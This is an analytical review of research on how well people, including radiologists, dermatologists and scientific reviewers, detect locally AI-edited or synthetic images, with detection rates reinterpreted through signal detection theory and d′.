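The gaze measure is the share of viewing time spent on the edit divided by the share of the picture that the edit covers. Someone looking around at random would score 1. The second and third rows give logistic regression coefficients, which are changes in the logarithm of the odds. The coefficient of 0.774 multiplies the odds of a correct judgement by about 2.2, which would raise a hit rate of 40% to 59%. The coefficient of −0.611 cuts the odds of looking at an edit and missing it by almost half.

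With twelve tests, one or two p-values could easily fall below the usual threshold of 0.05 by chance. Deng therefore applied the Bonferroni correction, which divides the threshold by the number of tests, lowering it to about 0.004. Three effects remained significant: the effect of size on relative gaze, and the effects of plausibility on correct judgements and on look-but-fail-to-see errors. Deng concludes that noticing an edit and judging it to be fake are separate stages, and that the first depends on size and the second on plausibility.

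### How much of this holds up

The evidence that larger edits attract more attention is weaker than it sounds. Participants spent 15.5% of their viewing time on the small edits and 59.5% on the large ones, but the large edits covered about four times as much of the picture, so they would have received more viewing time even if people looked at random. Relative to their area, the small edits received more attention, which is why the coefficient in the table is negative.

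That coefficient of 1.96 is also puzzlingly large. If every small edit covered at least 5% of its picture and every large edit at most 40%, the published viewing times would limit the difference to about 1.6. Perhaps some edits missed their target size.

More importantly, neither figure shows that the edits themselves attracted attention, because people look at dogs and cats in photographs whether or not AI has drawn them. A better test would compare the time people spent looking at the edited region with the time they spent on the same region of the original photograph. Participants saw some unedited photographs, but Deng left those trials out of this analysis. Without them, we also can't calculate a false-alarm rate to compare with the 49% hit rate, so we can't calculate d′.

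The effect of plausibility on judgement is more convincing. It is large, it survived the correction, and it makes sense that replacing a dog with a toaster would arouse more suspicion than replacing it with a cat. But the p-values are probably too small, because the statistical model allowed for some participants being better at the task but not for some photographs being easier, or for the effect of plausibility varying between people and between photographs. Deng acknowledges that the model is lenient. Allowing for easier photographs barely changed the estimates for size, but it doesn't account for variation in the effect of plausibility.

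Whether the size of an edit affects judgement is still unclear. An earlier version of the analysis, which used a linear model instead of a logistic one, found no sign of an effect (p = 0.816 for correct judgements and 0.839 for look-but-fail-to-see errors). The logistic model found weak effects that were not significant after the correction. Large edits were more often caught, but also more often looked at and missed. Both are possible because the two rows cover different trials. The look-but-fail-to-see row counts only trials in which the person looked at the edit, and people's eyes often cross a large region without any particular interest in it.

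Fifty-nine participants is a small sample, and webcams track gaze much less precisely than laboratory equipment. Deng cites online replications in which effects were 20–30% weaker than in the laboratory. A webcam could have recorded a glance just beside a small edit as a look at it, or a look at the edit as a glance beside it, so the figure of 1,381 trials is approximate.

The term "look-but-fail-to-see" also covers two different failures in this study. The radiologists apparently didn't notice the gorilla at all. A participant who looked at the cat presumably saw a cat, but had no reason to think it had once been a dog. *From “satisfaction of search” to “subsequent search misses”* (Adamo, Gereke and colleagues, 2021) sets out a finer classification used in radiology research. A radiologist may never look at an abnormality, may look too briefly to recognise it, or may look for long enough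 and wrongly dismiss it. Researchers usually tell brief looks from wrong dismissals by how long the gaze stayed on the abnormality, but this is unreliable because some abnormalities take longer to recognise than others.

A second look may help a reviewer who glanced too briefly at an altered toaster, but it won't expose a convincing fake cat. To catch that, the reviewer needs the original image or some knowledge of the scene.

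Size and plausibility also leave most of the variation between images unexplained. Deng used them to predict how often people would look at an edit and miss it. The predictions had a correlation of 0.48 with the actual rates, so they explained less than a quarter of the variation. A neural network trained to imitate people's eye movements did slightly better, at 0.55.

Deng suggests that platforms could use such a network to identify edits that people would hardly look at and exempt them from the "Made with AI" label. This might spare photographers a label for removing a stray object. But an edit that nobody looks at can still change what the picture means, and the exemption would remove the warning where viewers are least likely to notice the edit.

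### Checking the requested edit and stopping

Reviewers usually know about one change in advance. If someone asked for a red jacket, the reviewer checks that the jacket is red and may approve the picture without noticing that the wearer's face has also changed. Radiologists have worried about a similar problem since the 1960s: a doctor who finds one fracture is more likely to overlook another in the same image. They called this "satisfaction of search", on the theory that the doctor is satisfied with the first finding and stops looking. Psychologists now prefer "subsequent search misses", which doesn't assume a cause. According to Adamo and colleagues, such misses account for up to a third of certain kinds of radiological reading error.

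Hollingworth, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Satisfaction of search*, measured the effect in photographs of forests and jungles. They hid semi-transparent faces in the foliage and asked 60 people to click on every face they could find. Each scene contained zero, one or two faces, some of which stood out while others blended in. The same hidden face appeared alone for some participants and with an easy one for others, so the only difference was whether there was another face to find.

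People found 58.3% of the hard faces that appeared alone, but only 48.1% of those that shared a scene with an easy face. When the experiment was repeated at a conference, 18 radiologists found 68.5% of the hard faces alone and 50.0% with an easy one. Their larger drop may be partly due to chance, because the group was small and each radiologist saw only six scenes of each kind.

People also gave up sooner once they had found something. They searched for 12.8 seconds when they found the easy face but missed the hard one, compared with 16.5 seconds when they missed a hard face that was alone in the scene. Participants who kept looking for longer after an easy find tended to have a smaller drop (correlation −0.32). Extra search time therefore accounts for only about a tenth of the variation in the drop between people, and those who searched for longer may also have been more careful in other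 ways.

Earlier research had often found that people reading medical images did not stop searching sooner after finding one abnormality. But a study that Hollingworth and colleagues describe suggests that they may still neglect other areas, even when their total reading time stays about the same. Radiologists reading chest scans spent about 9 seconds longer on the slices that contained an obvious nodule and about 12 seconds less on the remaining slices, so the overall reading time hardly changed. A reviewer who lingers over the red jacket could similarly neglect the rest of the picture without finishing any earlier.

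Two other explanations are that finding one target may lead people to look for more of the same kind, and that keeping the first target in mind may leave less attention for the second. Adamo and colleagues conclude that both have some support and that no single theory explains all the results.

Researchers also disagree about how large the effect is, because the usual way of measuring it exaggerates it. Researchers usually count only the trials in which people found the easy target first. This discards the trials in which the hard target was noticeable enough to be found first, so those that remain are harder than average. When Becker, Anderson and Brascamp (2020) corrected for this bias in *A novel, unbiased approach to evaluating subsequent search misses*, the effect was no longer significant in two of their own data sets. Hollingworth and colleagues applied the same correction and still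 found a loss. People who had found the easy face first found 46.2% of the hard ones, compared with an expected 55.4%.

Instructions can matter too. *Great expectations* (2021) compared people whose instructions set low or high expectations. The two groups found both targets about equally often (56% and 53% of the time), but the measured effect differed significantly between them. That is because the effect also depends on how well people do when there is only one target.

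Reviewers may miss edits more because they have only a vague idea of what to look for than because they have already found something else. Wolfe and colleagues had 12 people memorise three specific objects, such as one particular rabbit, and three categories, such as furniture. The participants then searched displays of up to 12 objects for anything on either list. They missed about 4% of the specific objects and 35% of the category members. Finding a specific object did not make them worse at finding a category member in the same display. When a display contained both, they found both 61.6% of the time, almost exactly the 61.4% expected if finding one had no effect on finding the other.

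Categories were also only a fifth of the targets in that experiment. But in an earlier experiment where both kinds were equally common, people still missed 27% of the category members and 9% of the specific objects. The question "has anything else changed?" is even vaguer than a search for furniture, and much less specific than "is the jacket red?" It might work better as a checklist of faces, hands, lettering and signs. Adamo and colleagues report that checklists can help people search for a mix of specific objects and categories, although they suspect the benefit depends on whether an image can contain more than one target.

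People also miss fewer of the remaining targets when each target is removed after they find it, according to experiments that Adamo and colleagues review. Review software could similarly grey out the jacket once the reviewer approves it, leaving visible only the parts of the picture that nobody asked to change.

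## How often do people detect a local edit without seeing the original?

In published tests, people who knew a picture might be edited but did not see the original caught between about a third and three quarters of local edits. They also flagged between a tenth and two fifths of unaltered photographs as edited. These rates depend heavily on which edits the researchers chose, so no single percentage describes how well people detect local edits.

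### Hand-made edits

The usual baseline, *Can people identify original and manipulated photos of real-world scenes?* (Nightingale, Wade and Watson, 2017), predates AI editors. The researchers took ten photographs of people in everyday scenes and made 30 altered versions by hand in GIMP, a free image editor. Some changes were physically possible, such as whitening teeth, smoothing away wrinkles and sweat, or adding a boat to a river. Others were impossible, such as tilting the top of a bridge at a different angle from the rest, or lighting a face from the opposite side to everything around it. Some versions combined all of these kinds of change.

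In the first experiment, 707 people each judged ten photographs online, five of them altered. They had no time limit and typically spent about half a minute on each photograph. They judged 60% of the altered photographs and 72% of the originals correctly, a false-alarm rate of 28%. The published d′ is 0.80, presumably an average of individual scores, since the pooled percentages give 0.84.

When people said a photograph had been altered, they saw it again under a grid of nine boxes and clicked the box where they thought the alteration was. They located 45% of the alterations, compared with 24% for random clicking. The scoring was generous, because a click on nearby evidence of the change also counted. But people who said a photograph had not been altered weren't asked to locate anything, so the 45% may understate what they could have found.

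A second experiment, with 659 people, fixed this by asking everyone to point to a possible change, whatever they had answered. Nightingale also took new photographs herself to be sure that nobody had edited them before. People correctly judged 65% of the altered photographs and 58% of the originals, and d′ fell to 0.56. They caught slightly more edits than the first group mainly because they were more willing to say "altered". Having to search every picture for a change may have made them more willing, though the photographs were also different.

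People in the second experiment located 56% of the alterations. When they guessed on the unaltered versions, 23% of their clicks landed where an alteration would have been. That is a fairer baseline than the 17% expected from random clicking on the new grid of 12 boxes, because people don't click at random.

People both flagged and located the edit in only about 47% of the altered photographs. In another 18%, they correctly said "altered" but clicked in the wrong place. In a further 10%, they judged the photograph unaltered but clicked in the right place. This means they clicked in the right place on about 29% of the altered photographs they judged unaltered. Guessing would give 23%, so people who missed an edit seem to have had little idea where it was.

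### Does it help if the edit is physically impossible?

Nightingale and colleagues expected people to catch more of the impossible changes, since these leave evidence in the picture. The first experiment supported this, though its design slightly favored the prediction because the "impossible" group included the versions that combined every kind of change. In the second experiment, contrary to the prediction, people both flagged and located more of the added or removed objects than of the faulty shadows or leaning buildings.

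People may be poor at checking shadows and angles, and they seem to accept shadows that are roughly right. Nightingale and colleagues cite earlier work with simple computer-generated scenes, in which viewers spotted nearly all the shadows that ran in opposite directions but did only slightly better than chance when the lights were on the same side of the room.

The size of the pixel change predicted detection better. The researchers measured the average difference in colour and brightness between each altered photograph and its original. In the second experiment, this difference had a correlation of 0.80 with the share of people who caught the edit. In the first, the correlation was only 0.34 and not statistically significant, perhaps because compression had added noise to the image files. The relationship is surprising because nobody in these experiments saw the originals, and Simons and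 colleagues found no reliable effect of colour difference even among people who had seen them. Nightingale and colleagues suggest that bigger changes differ more from how viewers expect a scene to look. A bigger edit also gives the editor more chances to leave a visible mistake.

These results do not really contradict Deng's eye-tracking study, where plausibility mattered more than size, because "plausible" there meant that an object fit the scene, not that it was physically possible. A toaster that replaces a dog is physically possible, but anyone can see that it doesn't belong. Most people never check for physical errors such as a shadow pointing the wrong way.

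Airbrushing was especially hard to detect. In the second experiment, people seldom both flagged it and said where it was. That is worrying for cases like Rhiannon Morgan's, where the edit changed her skin.

### AI edits, one picture at a time

The largest test of AI images was an online game from Microsoft. *How good are humans at detecting AI-generated images?* (Roca, Cintron Roman and colleagues, 2025) analysed about 287,000 answers that about 12,500 players gave in the first week of August 2024. Each game showed 15 pictures drawn at random from 350 real photographs and about 700 AI images, most of which were generated from scratch.

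Players were right 62% of the time, which the researchers describe as slightly better than flipping a coin. But about 68% of the pictures they saw were AI images, so answering "AI" every time would have scored higher. The separate rates for AI and real images are more useful. Players got 63% of the AI images right, which implies they got about 59% of the real ones right, for a sensitivity (d′) of roughly 0.56.

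Players were right less than half the time on inpainted photographs, though Roca and colleagues give no exact figure. To make these pictures, software selected an object or area at random, an AI model described it, and Stable Diffusion XL, an image generator from 2023, drew a replacement from the description. A chair would become another chair. Such edits are about as plausible as edits can be, and are often harmless. Players also had to choose between "real" and "AI" for pictures that were mostly real, which may have pushed some towards "real". The researchers tried to show typical AI output, with a mix of easy and difficult images, but they didn't balance the mix for each generator and warn against using the results to rank the generators.

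The effect of choosing difficult images is clearest in *A Large-scale AI-generated Image Inpainting Benchmark* (Giakoumoglou, Karageorgiou and colleagues, 2025), which presents a dataset known as SAGI or DiQuID. For each photograph, a language model chose an object to replace and described in detail something that would suit the scene. Several inpainting systems, mostly based on Stable Diffusion, then generated the replacements.

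The researchers used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model that can read images, to sort the edited pictures. GPT-4o first judged whether an edited picture looked realistic. If it did, the model compared the picture with its original, once in each order, and judged which was authentic. The researchers labelled an edit "deceiving" if GPT-4o chose the edited picture at least once, or if it judged both pictures authentic both times. They put edits that passed only the first check in an intermediate group and labelled the rest "undeceiving".

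Forty-two people judged pictures from a set of 1,000, half of them unaltered, and drew boxes around anything they thought was edited. They correctly judged 74% of the undeceiving edits, 60% of the intermediate ones and 35% of the deceiving ones, which had already fooled a capable AI model. Their boxes were also less accurate on deceiving edits, with an average IoU of 0.13, compared with 0.40 on undeceiving ones. A reviewer who saw every edit these systems produced would catch a larger share than 35%, but someone who wants to deceive can make several versions and keep the best.

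Nebioglu, Bilgiç and Popescu (2026), in *AI-Generated Image Detectors Exploit Global Artifacts*, tested 153 people from ten countries. Each judged 20 single pictures as real or AI-edited, with no time limit and no feedback. In some edited pictures, the edit had also slightly changed the rest of the photograph; in the others, everything outside the edited region matched the original exactly. People correctly identified 71.6% of the real photographs, 63.8% of the edited pictures with changes elsewhere and 56.2% of those without. With a false-alarm rate of 28.4%, the hit rates for the two kinds of edit give a d′ of 0.92 and 0.73 respectively.

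### Why a score below 50% can still beat guessing

Participants in the study by Nebioglu and colleagues caught 56.2% of the edits, but they also said "edited" about 28% of the time when nothing had been edited. Someone who said "edited" 28% of the time without looking at the pictures would catch about 28% of the edits. The participants caught twice as many, so they did clearly better than guessing, though they were still not good at the task. Several researchers, including Nebioglu and colleagues, compare these percentages with a coin toss and describe 56.2% as close to guessing, but 50% is the right comparison only for someone who says "edited" half the time.

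The same reasoning applies to the 35% for deceiving edits. Giakoumoglou and colleagues don't report separately how people did on the unaltered photographs, but their other figures allow an estimate. Half of the pictures were unaltered, a quarter were deceiving and the other quarter were easier edits, on which people scored between 60% and 74%. Overall accuracy was 67% or 69% (the paper gives both). If u is the accuracy on unaltered photographs and e the accuracy on the easier edits, then

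0.5 × u + 0.25 × 0.35 + 0.25 × e = overall accuracy

and u comes out between about 80% and 90%. This assumes that each picture counted equally in the overall figure.

Participants flagged only 10–20% of the unaltered photographs as edited, but they caught 35% of the deceiving edits. Someone guessing "edited" at the same rate would have caught only 10–20% of them. The participants' d′ was between 0.4 and 0.9, which overlaps with the results for ordinary edits in the other experiments. They missed most of the deceiving edits partly because they were reluctant to call a photograph edited.

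Microsoft's players, by contrast, were close to guessing on inpainted pictures, and may have done no better. They detected fewer than 50% of them and wrongly flagged about 41% of the real photographs, which gives a d′ below about 0.25. However, some of the real photographs were unusually misleading. The three pictures that players most often got wrong were all real, and only 12.6% of players correctly judged a photograph of American troops in Afghanistan that showed strange light and helicopter blades frozen in mid-air.

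| Test | Edits | Edited pictures judged correctly | Unaltered pictures judged correctly | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nightingale and colleagues, first experiment | Made by hand | 60% | 72% | 0.80 |
| Nightingale and colleagues, second experiment | Made by hand | 65% | 58% | 0.56 |
| Roca and colleagues | Inpainted, object redrawn from its description | Below 50% | About 59% | Below about 0.25 |
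| Giakoumoglou and colleagues | Inpainted, undeceiving | 74% | About 80–90% | About 1.5–2.0 |
| Giakoumoglou and colleagues | Inpainted, deceiving | 35% | About 80–90% | About 0.4–0.9 |
| Nebioglu and colleagues | Inpainted, slight changes elsewhere | 63.8% | 71.6% | 0.92 |
| Nebioglu and colleagues | Inpainted, no changes elsewhere | 56.2% | 71.6% | 0.73 |

The approximate figures are estimates from the published rates. The table leaves out Deng's study, which has no published false-alarm rate.

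### Choosing between two pictures

Researchers can avoid the problem of the criterion by showing people two pictures and asking which one is edited. People have to choose one, however suspicious or trusting they are, so a score of 50% means guessing. *CannyEdit* (Xie, Gao and colleagues, 2025) used this method to test its own editing system, built on the image generator FLUX.1, with 96 general users and 41 people with training or experience in AI-generated images. Each pair contained an AI edit and a real photograph. The paper describes the photograph only as real and unedited, so it may not have been the original of the edited picture.

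| Editing system | Edit correctly identified, general users | Edit correctly identified, experts |
|---|---|---|
| KV-Edit | 87.0% | 89.1% |
| BrushEdit | 79.2% | 82.0% |
| PowerPaint-FLUX | 76.1% | 88.0% |
| CannyEdit | 49.2% | 42.0% |

General users could not tell CannyEdit's pictures from real photographs. The simplest reading is that the experts were guessing too, since their 42% has a margin of error of about 8 percentage points either way, which just includes 50%. If they really did do worse than chance, a different criterion for calling a picture edited can't explain it here, and they tended to take the edited picture for the genuine one.

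There are two reasons not to treat 49% as the rate for AI edits in general. Xie and colleagues included only edits that followed the request, so participants never saw the system's failures. They were also comparing their own system with its rivals. However, the result is more impressive because they kept only participants who could recognise other systems' edits at least three times in four.

### Why the figures differ

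Some of the gap between tests comes from the form of the question. Choosing between two pictures is easier than judging one, because a viewer gets evidence from both. In signal detection theory, someone with a neutral criterion who judges single pictures, half of them edited, is right with probability Φ(d′/2), where Φ converts a position on the standard bell curve into the proportion below it. The same person choosing between two pictures is right with probability Φ(d′/√2). For a d′ of 0.92, that is 68% with single pictures and 74% with pairs. The 76–89% for CannyEdit's rivals therefore corresponds to a d′ of about 1.0 to 1.7, similar to the easier edits in the table, so those rates are less remarkable than they look.

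The choice of images and editing system matters much more. In one experiment, sorting the images with GPT-4o moved people's accuracy from 74% to 35%. In the CannyEdit study, general users' success was 27 to 38 percentage points lower on CannyEdit's edits than on a rival system's. With differences this large, we can learn little by comparing one research group's average with another's.

For the same reason, these tests don't show a steady decline as editors improve. The d′ of 0.73–0.92 for the AI edits in the 2026 experiment is about the same as the 0.80 for the edits Nightingale made in GIMP nine years earlier. The photographs and participants differed, but nothing here suggests that the early AI edits were harder to spot than a careful person's. The 2026 experiment also used old software (Kandinsky 2.2, OpenJourney and Stable Diffusion 1.4, which dates from 2022).

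Larger edits were somewhat easier to catch. Nebioglu and colleagues report hit rates of 68.1% for large edits and 61.2% for small ones when the rest of the picture had also changed, and 59.4% for large edits and 54.3% for small ones when it hadn't. The difference of five to seven points is modest, and people would presumably have caught only a minority of the small edits they missed if those edits had been larger.

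The subject of the photograph seems to matter as well. Microsoft's players did best with pictures of people and worst with landscapes, although that result mainly concerns wholly generated images. For local edits, Nebioglu and colleagues looked separately at pictures in which the edit lay away from the most noticeable content, such as a face or a sign:

| Photographs | Hit rate, slight changes elsewhere | Hit rate, no changes elsewhere |
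|---|---|---|
| Faces | 70.6% | 55.1% |
| Street scenes with signs and text | 61.7% | 56.5% |
| Indoor scenes without faces | 57.9% | 57.3% |

People were better at detecting edits in portraits than in other photographs only when an edit elsewhere in the image had also slightly changed the face. When nothing outside the edited region had changed, they caught 55–57% of the edits whatever the photograph showed. So they seem to have recognised many of the edited portraits from side effects rather than from the edit itself. People may also have been readier to call portraits fake, which can't be checked because the researchers give only one false-alarm rate for all the photographs. Such a bias wouldn't explain the 15-point difference between the two columns, because both contain portraits.

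Instruction-based editors may redraw the whole picture, so a slightly wrong face can alert a reviewer to an edit in the background. Reviewers will lose that clue as editors get better at changing only what users ask for.

### Edits made with the newest systems

No published study appears to have measured how often people detect local edits made with 2026 image editors, such as GPT Image 2.6 or Nano Banana 2.1, when they see only the edited image. Several recent papers study similar subjects but test people on a different task.

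Nichols, Appapogu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-axis Analysis of Image Manipulation Localization*, collected judgements from 1,829 online workers on 4,950 pictures. They asked whether each picture was manipulated, but they also named an object to look at and showed a second copy of the picture with the object's region marked. The answers helped the researchers sort edits by how realistic they looked, but they provide little evidence of whether anyone would have found the edits unaided. For *Can You Find the Edit When Nothing Looks Wrong?* (2026), three experts checked 500 pairs of edited pictures to see whether the masks matched the visible edits and whether deliberate mistakes had come out as intended, so they knew about the edits from the start.

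The nearest evidence on newer image generators concerns wholly synthetic pictures. In *Can You Trust What You See?*, Tan, Cinar and Benyekhlef (2026) took 200 real photographs of the kind people submit in consumer and insurance disputes, such as dented cars, spoiled food and damaged parcels. GPT-4o described each photograph, and six image generators each produced a synthetic version from the description. The 136 participants, all members of the public, correctly distinguished real from synthetic images 64.8% of the time overall. Their accuracy was 48.5% for Google's Gemini-3-Pro-Image and 51.0% for Black Forest Labs' Flux-2-Max, the two most convincing generators.

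Tan and colleagues call these two figures indistinguishable from chance. If the figures are hit rates (the share of fakes that people caught), that is true only if people also called about half of the real photographs fake. Even so, people caught far fewer pictures from these two generators than from the others. Local edits made with the same models might be even harder to detect, since most of the picture would be a real photograph, or they might be easier, because new content has to match the light, grain and focus around it.

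Everyone in these picture tests knew that some of what they saw might be fake. *Can Loan Processors and Underwriters Spot AI-Edited Statements?* (Ren, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested document reviewers without that warning. The study used AI agents to replace the names, addresses and identifying numbers in 47 genuine bank statements, payslips and tax forms, producing 134 forged files for three fictitious loan applicants. Three freelancers who had worked as underwriters or loan processors each reviewed one applicant's files. They were told to report any doubts about authenticity, but not that the files were forgeries.

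Of the reviewers' 132 judgements, 14 (10.6%) cited something that the editing had changed. All 14 cited numbers that didn't match, such as an account number that differed between two parts of a statement. The reviewers cited such mismatches for 9 of the 23 files that had an internal contradiction, 5 of the 78 that were inconsistent only with another file, and none of the 31 in which the researchers found no contradiction. They also thought some statements looked cropped or had inconsistent backgrounds, but the genuine statements also looked that way.

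The 10.6% can't be applied to photographs, and it isn't a reliable estimate for the profession either, because the study had three reviewers and no genuine files for comparison. The reasons the reviewers gave are more informative than the rate. The appearance of the files never led them to a real edit, and they caught edits only where one piece of information contradicted another. Similarly, a reviewer looking at a photograph of a price tag with one altered digit could catch the change only if the right price appeared somewhere else.

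## Do expertise, training and extra time help?

Training with feedback helps people tell altered photographs from real ones, at least for the length of an experiment. Expertise helps when an edit breaks a rule the expert knows, but otherwise may not help at all. The effect of extra time is harder to judge, because people usually choose how long to look.

A remedy is worth paying for only if it raises d′, the measure of how well reviewers distinguish altered images from genuine ones. If it only makes reviewers more suspicious, they will also reject more genuine photographs, and a manager could get the same result for free by telling them to flag more images.

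### Training with feedback

For *Human Detection of Machine-Manipulated Media*, Groh and colleagues ran a game on a public website from August 2018 to May 2019. Visitors saw two photographs and chose the one from which AI had removed a person or an object. The site then revealed the answer. About 16,500 visitors made 242,216 guesses. Among those who saw at least ten pairs, accuracy rose from 78% on the first pair to 88% on the tenth, and then levelled off. Ten pairs took an average of 74 seconds.

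Greater suspicion can't explain this improvement, because players had to pick one photograph from every pair. The later pictures weren't easier either, because the site showed them in random order. The scores correspond to a rise in d′ from about 1.1 to 1.7. Players improved on both the well-made removals (from 75% to 83%) and the poor ones (from 82% to 94%).

It is less clear what the players learned. The altered photographs came from 440 that visitors had submitted, while the unaltered ones came from a standard research collection of about 5,000. Players may have learned to tell the two collections apart. Groh and colleagues suggest that they may also have learned which photographs allow a convincing removal. Neither skill would help a reviewer whose edited and unedited pictures come from the same source and look alike.

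Every player received feedback, so we can't separate its effect from that of practice. Practice alone may improve accuracy only a little. Tan and colleagues' participants judged twenty images of damaged goods and other evidence without feedback, and their accuracy was 63.2% on the first five and 64.2% on the last five.

In *Feedback and education improve human detection of image manipulation on social media*, Hoq, Facciani and Weninger (2025) tested 268 people, following a plan they had registered in advance. Each person judged 16 real and 16 hand-edited images from an online forum for Photoshop jokes and contests. Of the 268, 93 received no feedback, 94 were told whether each answer was right, and the other 81 were told this and also received a short lesson on the type of edit when they got one wrong.

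The group without feedback judged 18.0 of the 32 images correctly, compared with 22.1 for feedback alone and 22.3 for feedback with lessons. The published averages also allow an estimate of how each group did on the real images:

| Images judged correctly | No feedback | Feedback | Feedback and lessons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Something erased | 40% | 62% | 57% |
| Part of the picture copied elsewhere in it | 57% | 69% | 70% |
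| Part of another picture added | 62% | 75% | 78% |
| Touched up | 65% | 67% | 74% |
| All altered images | 56% | 68% | 70% |
| Real images (estimated) | 57% | 70% | 69% |
| d′ (estimated) | 0.3 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

Feedback improved performance on real and altered images by about the same amount, so it raised d′ (how well people told the two apart) and barely changed the criterion (how readily they called an image altered). People with feedback still missed about three in ten altered images and wrongly flagged about three in ten real ones.

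Feedback alone made no significant difference to how well people did on touch-ups, such as smoothing and colour correction, which are the edits most like the one to Rhiannon Morgan's skin. The group with lessons did better on these, at 74%. The lessons may have helped, but this is one of several comparisons, so the result could be chance, and the lessons added almost nothing overall.

People who received feedback were already about 13 percentage points ahead on the first four images, as large a lead as they had over the whole test. They answered the first of those images before receiving any feedback. Hoq and colleagues interpret the early lead as rapid learning, but people may also have taken more care once they saw that someone was marking their answers.

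Neither experiment retested people days or weeks later, or tested them on a type of edit they hadn't practised on. Hoq and colleagues note that the effects of media literacy training often fade. New types of edit could be a bigger problem than fading for reviewers of AI-edited images, because a developer can update the editor and remove the flaws they learned to spot. Altered images were also common in both experiments, and reviewers may behave differently when harmful edits are rare.

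### What experts can recognise

Experts know what is normal in the pictures they work with. A radiologist knows how airways branch, a photographer knows that shadows should match the position of the light, and a loan underwriter knows which figures on a payslip should add up. They may notice an edit that gets one of these details wrong when other people would miss it.

An early study of radiologists shows both the advantage of expertise and its limits. In *CT-GAN*, Mirsky, Mahler and colleagues (2019) tampered with CT scans, which show the body as a stack of X-ray slices. In one test, a radiologist examined ten scans with real lung tumours and ten into which software had pasted a tumour from another patient. The radiologist caught all ten fakes but wrongly flagged three of the real scans as fake. The pasted tumours cut through airways, had edges that didn't line up, and had a different grain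 from the surrounding tissue.

Radiologists did much worse when an AI model generated the change to fit the surrounding tissue. Three radiologists with two to seven years of experience first diagnosed 80 scans without knowing about the tampering. Like the radiologists who overlooked the gorilla, they were doing an ordinary search for nodules. They diagnosed cancer in 99% of the patients with added tumours and judged 94% of those with removed tumours to be healthy. Only one mentioned anything odd, which was noise in a single scan.

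The researchers then explained the tampering and asked the same radiologists to find the fakes in 20 more scans. The radiologists still took the added tumours for real 60% or 70% of the time (the paper gives both figures) and missed the removals 87% or 90% of the time. The warning helped somewhat with added tumours, and one radiologist identified several of them from a pattern. With removals, the warning seems only to have made the radiologists more suspicious. Between them, they recognised 2 removals in 30 chances and reported 5 that had never happened.

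This study was small and tested an AI model that is now old, but the difference between the two kinds of fake is easy to understand. The pasted tumours did not match the anatomy around them. When a fake tumour fits its surroundings, or a real one is removed and the lung looks healthy, the scan has no such mismatch, and the radiologist would need other evidence, such as an earlier scan of the same patient.

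### Recent tests of doctors

Doctors can still spot some newer AI images, but years of experience don't reliably make them better at it. The Radiological Society of North America's *Deepfake X-Rays Fool Radiologists and AI* (2026) describes a test in which 17 radiologists first rated the quality of a set of X-rays, half of which ChatGPT had generated. Without a warning, only seven of the 17 radiologists (41%) noticed the fakes, according to the abstract in Neuroscience News' *AI-Generated Medical Images Deceive Even Top Radiologists*. After a warning, they judged 75% of the X-rays correctly on average, with individual scores from 58% to 92%.

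The reviewers' experience ranged from 0 to 40 years and did not correlate with accuracy, but specialists in bones and joints did better than the others. This makes sense because the researchers found that many fakes had bones that were too smooth, spines that were too straight, and unusually clean fractures, often on only one side of the bone.

These X-rays were wholly synthetic. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested something closer to a local edit in *Detectability and healthcare implications of generative AI–synthesized chest radiographs*. They gave two current image models a real, healthy chest X-ray and asked for a version with a disease, such as pneumonia or a collapsed lung. For comparison, they also had the models make diseased X-rays from a written description alone.

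Four radiologists caught 56% of the fake X-rays generated from text but only 34% of those based on a real X-ray. They wrongly flagged 7.6% of genuine X-rays. These rates give a d′ of about 1.6 for the first kind and 1.0 for the second. Because d′ measures how well the radiologists could tell fake from genuine, separately from how willing they were to flag an image, the gap means the fakes based on a real X-ray were harder to recognise. A model that starts from a real X-ray can keep a real patient's anatomy and much of the original grain, which leaves fewer mistakes for a radiologist to find.

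Caution also lowered the hit rates. A reader with a d′ of 1.0 and a neutral criterion would catch about 69% of the fakes based on real X-rays but also flag about 31% of genuine ones. The least experienced radiologist, with four years' experience, caught only 12% of these fakes. Wang and colleagues then paired each fake a radiologist had missed with a genuine X-ray of the same disease and asked that radiologist which was synthetic. The least experienced radiologist chose correctly 69% of the time, so this reader could often see some difference but had not called the fake synthetic when it was shown alone.

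Together, the four radiologists picked out 82% of the fakes they had previously missed. The genuine X-ray gave them an example of a real one, but it was not the one the model had edited, so this was not paired review. The two most experienced radiologists scored above 90% and the other two between 61% and 79%. With only four readers, this gap may not be due to experience. *PanoDiff-SR* (2025) has the same problem, as it tested synthetic dental X-rays on only six readers. The three more experienced readers did better, but the difference between individual readers was not statistically significant.

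Combining several reviewers' opinions may help more than choosing a more experienced reviewer. In *Eyes Tell the Truth* (2025), radiologists working alone correctly judged 86% of real chest X-rays and 74% of synthetic ones. When they voted, they correctly judged 96.7% of all the images. Voting cancels out individual mistakes only if people make different ones, so it would help less with an edit that fools nearly everyone.

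### When experts don't use what they know

Expertise in a subject doesn't guarantee that a reviewer will spot a fake image of it. In *When expertise fails*, Shapiro, Cohen and colleagues (2026) showed 31 dermatologists three real photographs of people with vitiligo, a condition in which patches of skin lose their colour, and one AI-generated photograph. Eight of the nine doctors still in training recognised the fake, but only eight of the 22 experienced doctors did. All three leading vitiligo specialists judged it to be real.

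After the researchers revealed the answer, all three specialists pointed out that the hair growing from the pale patches had kept its colour, whereas it often turns white in real vitiligo. None of the trainees mentioned this, and they talked instead about the texture of the image or a feeling that something was off. The specialists had apparently used their knowledge to recognise the disease rather than to question the photograph.

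The experienced doctors were more suspicious of real photographs than the trainees were, so their result does not show that they were too trusting. The published accuracy figures imply that they wrongly flagged about 61% of the real photographs, compared with 44% for the trainees. Shapiro and colleagues acknowledge that the result might reflect the single fake image the study used, or the younger trainees' greater familiarity with AI pictures.

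General experience with AI images doesn't guarantee success. In the CannyEdit study, experts did no better than ordinary users on that system's edits.

### Reviewers of scientific images

Edits to scientific images are especially hard to catch, because they can change an experiment's apparent result without making the image look unusual. In *Biomedical Research Images Manipulated by Generative AI to Alter Scientific Outcomes*, Luo, Tang and colleagues (2026) used ChatGPT Images 2.0 to reverse what 52 published images appeared to show. The images included photographs of tumours grown in laboratory animals and western blots, in which the darkness of a band indicates how much of a protein a sample contains.

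The 24 reviewers all had doctorates, more than five years of experience and a record of reviewing papers in relevant fields. They caught 38.5% of the edited images and wrongly flagged 38.5% of the authentic ones, so they did no better than guessing (d′ = 0).

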